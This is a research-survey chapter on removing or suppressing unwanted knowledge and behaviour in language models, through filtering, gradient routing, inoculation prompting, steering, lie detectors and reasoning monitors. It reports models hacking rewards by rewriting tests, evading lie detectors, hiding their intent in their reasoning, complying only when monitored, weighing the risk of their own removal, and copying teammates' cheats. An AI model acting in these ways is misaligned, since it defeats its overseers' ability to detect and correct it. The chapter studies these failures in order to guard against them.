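1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist. About 92 per cent of documents pass this check and stay in.
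2. A small classifier reads the other documents and removes those that it judges to concern the dangerous topics.

The strictest version removed everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total compute. The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics when each possible answer was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

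A relearning test helps to show whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed. Researchers train the model further on the forbidden subject and measure how quickly the knowledge appears. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Models with safeguards added after ordinary training resisted less than a tenth as much. The tests stopped at 10,000 steps, so they don't show how much training would fully restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run that many steps can probably run more, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data.

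In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured full recovery in much smaller models trained on Wikipedia. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. One that had also missed the medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 92 million. A third model had learned biology and then gone through unlearning, which corrupts a model's internal handling of a subject. It needed only 13 million. The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models had to make up more than half of what they had missed.

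Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The researchers also added documents with false biology to the training text, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

### Facts and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against unwanted dispositions. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models, even after safety training. They suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it.

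O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to dispositions but not to facts. The details of how a virus spreads are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work them out. A disposition to insult people or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

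Deception is closer to a disposition than to a piece of knowledge. A coding agent that has read nothing about deceit can learn by trial and error that it gets a better rating when it leaves a failed test out of its report. Filtering the training data could remove facts that would help the agent deceive, such as how its overseers monitor it, but leaving out the failed test would still earn the better rating.

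### Confining updates to a part that designers can delete

Another approach lets the model learn from the unwanted data but controls where the learning is stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of each example's gradient (the adjustments it calls for) by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets an adjustment through and a value of 0 blocks it. To remove an ability, they follow three steps:

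1. Expand: add extra neurons to the network.
2. Route: on examples marked as unwanted, direct the learning to the extra neurons and reduce or block it elsewhere. Train normally on everything else.
3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons after training, then train briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

Designers could filter the data if every unwanted example were labeled, but routing has an advantage when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to continue stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. However, routing also worsened the model's performance on the other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of routed data.

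Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have specialised in forests, they also respond to unmarked forest stories and help predict them, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much learning still leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and routed updates from text labelled as Spanish to a part of the network that they later deleted. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent had leaked. A filter relying on the same labels would have let all 144 million tokens through. Leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64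 million parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the routed model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model with the strictest filter. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than that model, because it could still learn from those articles. Routing required about 5 or 6 per cent more computing for the same general ability.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, had its own removable module, so one training run could supply different versions to different users. When half the data had no labels, the model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary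 model 85 per cent of the way through. In both cases, some of the remaining ability is general language ability, which helps with every subject.

### Routing in reinforcement learning

Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to behaviour, in a small grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could see which goal it reached in only some episodes. The agent could see which goals were observed. When the designers penalised it for reaching an observed ghost, it learned to avoid observed ghosts and go to nearby unobserved ones.

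With routing, the agent had two modules, one updated by observed visits to the diamond and the other by observed visits to the ghost. The researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond module. It did about as well with 5 per cent of goals observed as other methods did with 30 per cent.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In their main task, a model has to combine numbers to reach a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returns both a solution and the program that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. The model can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or swapping the problem for an easier one. The researchers used a monitor that detects only the first of these.

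Under a penalty for detected cheating, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B stopped replacing tests but removed the rule about numbers in about 26 per cent of its answers. The argument about bans predicts this kind of close substitute. Designers who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, adds two groups of neurons and leaves the reward unchanged. Answers that the monitor flags update only the "forget" group, while all other answers update both groups. Flagged answers update the forget group twice as strongly, because otherwise training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating, and the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward. The researchers also trained the model on separate programming problems with the forget group switched off, so that it would work without that group.

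During training, the model cheated by replacing the tests in up to 38 per cent of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget group, it cheated in 1.6 per cent of answers, compared with 4.7 per cent before training. It also still solved far more puzzles than it had at the start. When the researchers instead updated both groups on every answer and then deleted one, the model cheated in about 22 per cent of answers, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

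The method worked here partly because undetected cheating never became common. A model that already earns full reward by replacing tests gains nothing from another trick. In some of Ward and colleagues' smaller environments, the model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deleting the forget group still removed most of them. Absorption may explain this, but the researchers call their evidence for it weak.

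Routing can also fail because it doesn't change the reward. In one environment, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, so it never produced an honest answer for training to reinforce, and a penalty did slightly better. Deleting the forget group can also remove skills the model needs for the task. Ward and colleagues chose monitors with simple blind spots, in settings where they knew penalties would backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice.

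Ward and colleagues also tested a version without reinforcement learning, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When told to cheat after training, the model did so on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30 per cent, which again suggests that filtering does little against a disposition to cheat. The comparison rests on one training run per method, and the researchers note that developers may not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

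### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, designers tell the model in its training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove that instruction when people use the model. They don't otherwise change the data, the reward or the network. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

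Training changes a model more when the model gives the example a low probability. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 per cent. The usual measure of error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 4.6. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the probability to 95 per cent, the error falls to 0.05. Training on the example then does little to make the model answer in Spanish when nobody has asked for it.

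To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and a character called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. The instruction therefore has to make the behaviour expected, not just make the training prompts differ from later ones.

The method can also stop a narrow habit from spreading. Models trained to write insecure code often become hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. The models still learned to write insecure code but were far less hostile on other subjects. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on the code alone makes a model more malicious in general because malice would explain the code, and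 that the instruction reduces this effect by supplying another explanation.

In reinforcement learning, the instruction doesn't make the unwanted behaviour rarer during training and may make it more common, because the behaviour still earns reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number puzzles that Ward and colleagues used, trained two Qwen models with a prompt that pointed out the loophole, and they exploited it nearly every time. Without that prompt, the trained models almost never did. They had learned to cheat when the prompt pointed out the loophole, so the cheating rate during training is a poor guide to how they behave afterwards.

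Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation on the company's own training environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged research. When the prompts presented cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Prompt instructions seem to work better than training on synthetic documents, which *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found did not inoculate models against this kind of spread.

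The results on the number puzzles also depend on how many of the puzzles allow cheating. Ward and colleagues found that when all of them did, inoculation reduced cheating without eliminating it, and models trained this way solved fewer puzzles than those trained with GRAFT. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating and the model had to solve the rest honestly, inoculation did as well as GRAFT on both cheating and puzzles solved.

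### A behaviour that stays behind its label

An inoculated model can still produce the behaviour when something in the prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, and the model later gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, including a harmless one.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with an invented word that no user can type. They first teach an unchanged model what the word means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then use the word as the instruction during training and delete it from the model's vocabulary before release.

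In one test, three models learned from dangerous advice about extreme sports that also included historical background, a feature the models were meant to learn. After ordinary inoculation with added clean examples, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when someone typed the English instruction. With the invented word, the figure was 0.1 per cent. The reckless advice returned when Africa and Holmes put the word back, so the method had hidden the trait without deleting it.

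GRAFT deleted more of the trait in the same tests, but also more of what designers wanted to keep. For example, a Gemma model gave historical background in 13 per cent of its answers after GRAFT and in 89 per cent after inoculation with the invented word. Hiding may be preferable for a skill that trusted users need, such as finding security flaws. But an attacker with the model's parameters could find strange prompts that brought back part of the trait in two of the three models. The invented word also failed against flattery and harassment. In the flattery test, nobody could reach the word by typing, but the models sometimes agreed with wrong answers without any prompting.

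### Changing internal directions during training

Designers can also change the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find a trait's direction, researchers average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. Two methods from 2025 use such directions in opposite ways.

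Concept ablation fine-tuning, proposed by Casademunt and colleagues, removes a direction from a network's activations during training. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the network continues with h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v. The removed component cannot affect the answer, so strengthening it would not lower the training loss. Designers then use the trained model without the intervention.

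Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds the direction instead, so the network continues with h + αv. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model can then match the training examples without moving in that direction itself. Suppose matching the examples requires a shift of 3 units towards flattery. If α is 3, the model doesn't have to learn any shift, and the flattery goes away when designers stop adding αv. If α is 2, the model learns the remaining 1 unit and keeps it.

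*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) lists both methods among the existing interventions in training. Ward and colleagues tested steering on the number puzzles, using a direction calculated from cheating and honest answers, and found that it reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. On a different set of coding problems, the steered models solved 36 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the starting model and 45 per cent for models trained without any intervention. The steering figure comes from only three training runs, which varied a lot, but it suggests that steering may damage general coding ability.

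### Labels, descriptions and directions

Filtering and routing both depend on labels. Shilov and colleagues point out that one classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but only 44 per cent of the text it flagged was hazardous, so a filter using it discards more harmless text than hazardous text. Routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering if the unlabelled cases resemble the labelled ones closely enough for the same neurons to handle them. Ward and colleagues warn that GRAFT will not remove undetected cheating if what the forget group learns doesn't carry over to it.

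Inoculation needs a description, but it can be quite general. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction worked for insecure code, for reward hacking and even for a set of odd but harmless opinions about art. Tan and colleagues also largely disabled a hidden trigger, a piece of text that made a model misbehave, with an instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token". The instruction did not identify the trigger or the poisoned examples.

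An inoculation instruction has to fit the unwanted behaviour, and small changes of wording can matter. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked much less well. They recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. Across four tests, the correlation between that strength and the later protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This selection method failed for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Adding the instruction to clean data seems to do little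 harm. It caused no significant loss on the tasks themselves, although it made one model worse at following instructions.

Computing a direction requires examples with and without the trait, and the model must show the trait clearly enough for the averages of the two sets to differ. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure produced no usable direction, though the researchers could sometimes use one from a related model. A direction may also represent more than the intended trait, in which case adding or removing it affects other abilities.

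Deception is hard to handle with labels or directions because, Smith and colleagues argue, researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Using a description avoids the need to sort individual examples. But designers can choose a good description only by checking that it produces deceptive behaviour, which requires them to recognise deception.

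## Testing whether an excluded behaviour is absent or hidden

Designers usually test a restriction by giving the trained model chances to misbehave and counting how often it does. A count of zero has three possible explanations. The model may never have learned the behaviour, it may have learned it and now suppress it, or it may show it only under conditions that the tests left out. To tell these apart, designers have to change something and watch what happens:

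| | After brief training that rewards the behaviour | After a change in the relevant condition, such as removing signs of a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Appears as slowly as in a model that never had it | Still absent |
| Learned but suppressed | Returns quickly | Still absent |
| Conditional | Returns quickly | Appears |

How quickly a model relearns a behaviour is weak evidence of whether the behaviour was hidden, unless it is compared with how quickly an equally capable model with no history of the behaviour learns it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were slow to learn dangerous biology, but a capable model may quickly pick up a simple habit, such as leaving failed tests out of a report, even if it never had that habit before.

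Changing the test conditions reveals a hidden behaviour only if designers guess which condition matters. The toy agents that behaved well in simulation but exploited a flaw in reality would have passed any number of simulated tests.

### When a detector becomes part of training

Designers who have a detector for the unwanted behaviour may want to use it in training as well as in testing. This can remove the behaviour or teach the model to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what determines which of these happens.

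The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 synthetic conversations. Each gives an AI assistant background information and a question, and includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

The experiment had three stages:

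1. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5 per cent of the conversations, using correct labels. It reads the internal activations of the original model.
2. They used the detector to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. These values represent a cheap reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie and an expensive one who sees only the answers that the detector flags.
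3. They trained language models on the resulting preferences, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge how many of the trained models' answers were lies.

Such a scheme is meant to reduce the cost of checking transcripts. Cundy (2025) said in a talk, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, that checking a single coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars. But the scheme leaves an incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still scores highest.

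Accurate detectors produced mostly honest models, while poor ones produced models that lied in over 80 per cent of their answers. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers that the model did not write. Against a detector that catches 57 per cent of lies, lying indiscriminately would score 2 × 0.43 − 0.57 ≈ 0.3 points on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth, so the model in the second row must have found the particular lies that the detector misses. With GRPO it could try many lies and learn which ones scored well, but DPO gave it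 little chance to experiment. DPO models lied in fewer than 25 per cent of answers at all realistic levels of detector accuracy.

The third factor was the penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying to almost nothing, but under a weak one about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. Under the weakest penalties, the model used the same template for almost every answer, beginning with "Responding with caution" in brackets. The detector always ran on the original model's activations, so the trained model could get past it only by changing its wording.

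The detector caught about 68 per cent of lies when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of truthful answers, and about 91 per cent when it was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent. Developers who want to save on expert reviews have a reason to choose the threshold with fewer false alarms, but that threshold also makes evasion more likely.

The exact figures probably won't carry over to other systems. The experiment used a single dataset, counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted the background information, and started from models that developers had already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models now use increasingly weak KL penalties, and that larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

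Many of the lies from the model in the second row scored just below the detector threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. A detector used in training can therefore still provide some evidence afterwards, but not by checking answers against the threshold the model has learned to stay below.

### Penalties on written reasoning

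A language model's written reasoning often reveals a plan to cheat. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) tried penalising such plans during coding tasks by having a monitor read the model's reasoning and making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Vaid (2026) recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that, under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

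Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in its solutions, and the share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

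Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, and that cheating grew in line with those features. Over the same number of tasks at the end, it would cheat 126 times, and the cheats it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46. A team that counted only openly discussed cheats would see a fall from 89 to 80 and might conclude that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

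Excluding a model's reasoning from the reward may not be enough to keep that reasoning honest. Vaid cites experiments from 2026 in which models learned to conceal cheating in their reasoning even though only their final actions were penalised, and they continued to do so on new tasks. Monitors that read only a model's output can also fail. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which models trained against a language-model judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, or to trick the judge by impersonating it.

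Written reasoning may also become less informative for reasons other than penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

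Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three kinds of damaged model tested, including one previously trained against a monitor.

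### Behaviour that depends on being watched

A model that behaves well whenever a detector is present doesn't have to fool it. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can strengthen this kind of behaviour even when the reward doesn't favour it.

Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open language model, to have traits that they thought ordinary training might produce. The model came to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. None of the training examples showed it acting differently when watched.

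The researchers then rewarded the model for following company rules that made it less helpful. In a sales task, it had to promote the paid plan to people who only needed the free one. In a coding task, it had to skip repairs for customers who didn't pay. In a third task, it had to withhold answers on certain subjects or pass the questions to a weaker model. Every training episode contained a file showing that the session was monitored. A model that always followed the rules and one that followed them only when watched would therefore earn the same reward.

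The table shows how much more often the model followed the rule in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, in percentage points.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 |
| Coding | 1 | 61 |
| Restricted subjects | 18 | 43 |

A gap of 95 points means that the model followed the sales rule in at least 95 per cent of monitored sessions and at most 5 per cent of unmonitored ones. Developers who tested it only in monitored sessions would have concluded that training had succeeded. In at least 92 per cent of monitored sessions, the model treated oversight as a reason to comply in its reasoning. In one sales session before reinforcement learning, it weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future users if a reviewer took the model out of service.

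The gap did not depend on the form of the warning. It remained when the researchers renamed the monitoring file, moved it, rewrote it as ordinary notes or replaced it with one sentence in the model's instructions. It also appeared when they trained a model on one of the three tasks and tested it on either of the other two.

Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this result. After the same training, a comparison model without the added traits showed no such gap in two of the three tasks. In the third, it showed some gap, which the researchers attribute to ordinary rule-following rather than reasoning about oversight. The full procedure gave the same result on one other open model and a partial result on a second, but failed on the Nemotron models.

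The researchers chose traits they expected to lead to oversight-dependent behaviour, and worded the tasks to bring out that kind of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that such a policy can grow under a reward that doesn't favour it, but not how often this happens in practice. The three tasks are variations on one conflict, and training lasted only 20 steps. In some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end, so longer training might have produced a model that always complied. On a separate test, where an agent had to summarise a recommendation to replace it, reinforcement learning made misreporting slightly less common.

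### Behaviour that enters after training

A model that behaves well alone, whether or not it is watched, may behave differently among other agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

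When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so no test of a lone agent could have revealed this difference.

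Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may simply show the agent how to cheat. There is evidence for both:

- Permission: a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen no cheat at all. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did so.
- Method: when lone agents saw a working cheat with no sign of who wrote it or whether it was accepted, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

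Agents could go on cheating after the example was gone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, even though no submission was labelled. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

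A warning in the team chat worked much less well when the cheat that agents saw was labelled "accepted". Despite the warning, 82 per cent of those agents cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

Some models were more susceptible than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments therefore show how readily cheating spreads in such conditions, but not how often it starts in working teams.

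### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model doesn't misbehave in any of 3,000 independent trials. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about 0.1 per cent. That would still allow about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour in a million uses. In general, n clean trials give an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

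The calculation requires independent trials. If designers run 30 different tasks 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing on a given task, they have only 30 independent trials. The limit is then about 9.5 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent limit also assumes that the detector catches every event. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. If the model has learned during training to evade the detector, it may catch almost none, and a clean record is then very little evidence that the behaviour is absent.

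Test conditions have to match those of real use. In one of Vaid's experiments, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared record was empty, which puts the cheating rate in that condition below about 2 per cent. The same model cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat.

A policy that recognises tests can behave differently in them than in real use, however carefully designers choose the tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes that it is in real use, and mistakes a test for real use 1 per cent of the time. If it misbehaves at a rate r in real use, it will misbehave in tests at a rate of only 0.01 × r. If testing shows that the rate in tests is at most 0.1 per cent, r could still be as high as 10 per cent, or 100,000 events in a million uses. If the model mistakes only one test in 1,000 for real use, the same test result would allow r to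 be as high as 100 per cent.

More trials of the same kind would not solve this problem, because designers don't know how often the model is fooled. OpenAI reports that current models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

### A checklist for designers

Four kinds of test address the weaknesses of a simple count:

- Keep at least one detector out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this as a check on whether the model has adapted to the detectors used for labelling. The detector should rely on different evidence, since wording that fools one detector may fool a similar one. Designers also have to limit how they use its results. If they retrain whenever it raises an alarm and release the first model that passes, they are selecting for models that evade it.
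- Vary the signs of oversight. Designers can run the same tasks with and without a monitoring notice, a named reviewer or a warning about audits, and compare the rates. They should present each sign in several forms, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did. A difference is strong evidence of conditional behaviour. No difference is weaker evidence, because the model may recognise both versions as tests.
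- Try to restore the behaviour. Designers can remove any added filter or instruction, prompt the model directly, and train it briefly on examples of the behaviour. They should do the same with a comparison model that never had it. If the behaviour returns much faster in the restricted model, the restriction probably suppressed it without removing it.
- Test the model in company. Agents that will work in teams should face shared records that contain honest work, rejected cheats and accepted cheats. They should also get a new task afterwards, to show whether the habit persists. Vaid suggests that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn the others before a cheat is accepted.
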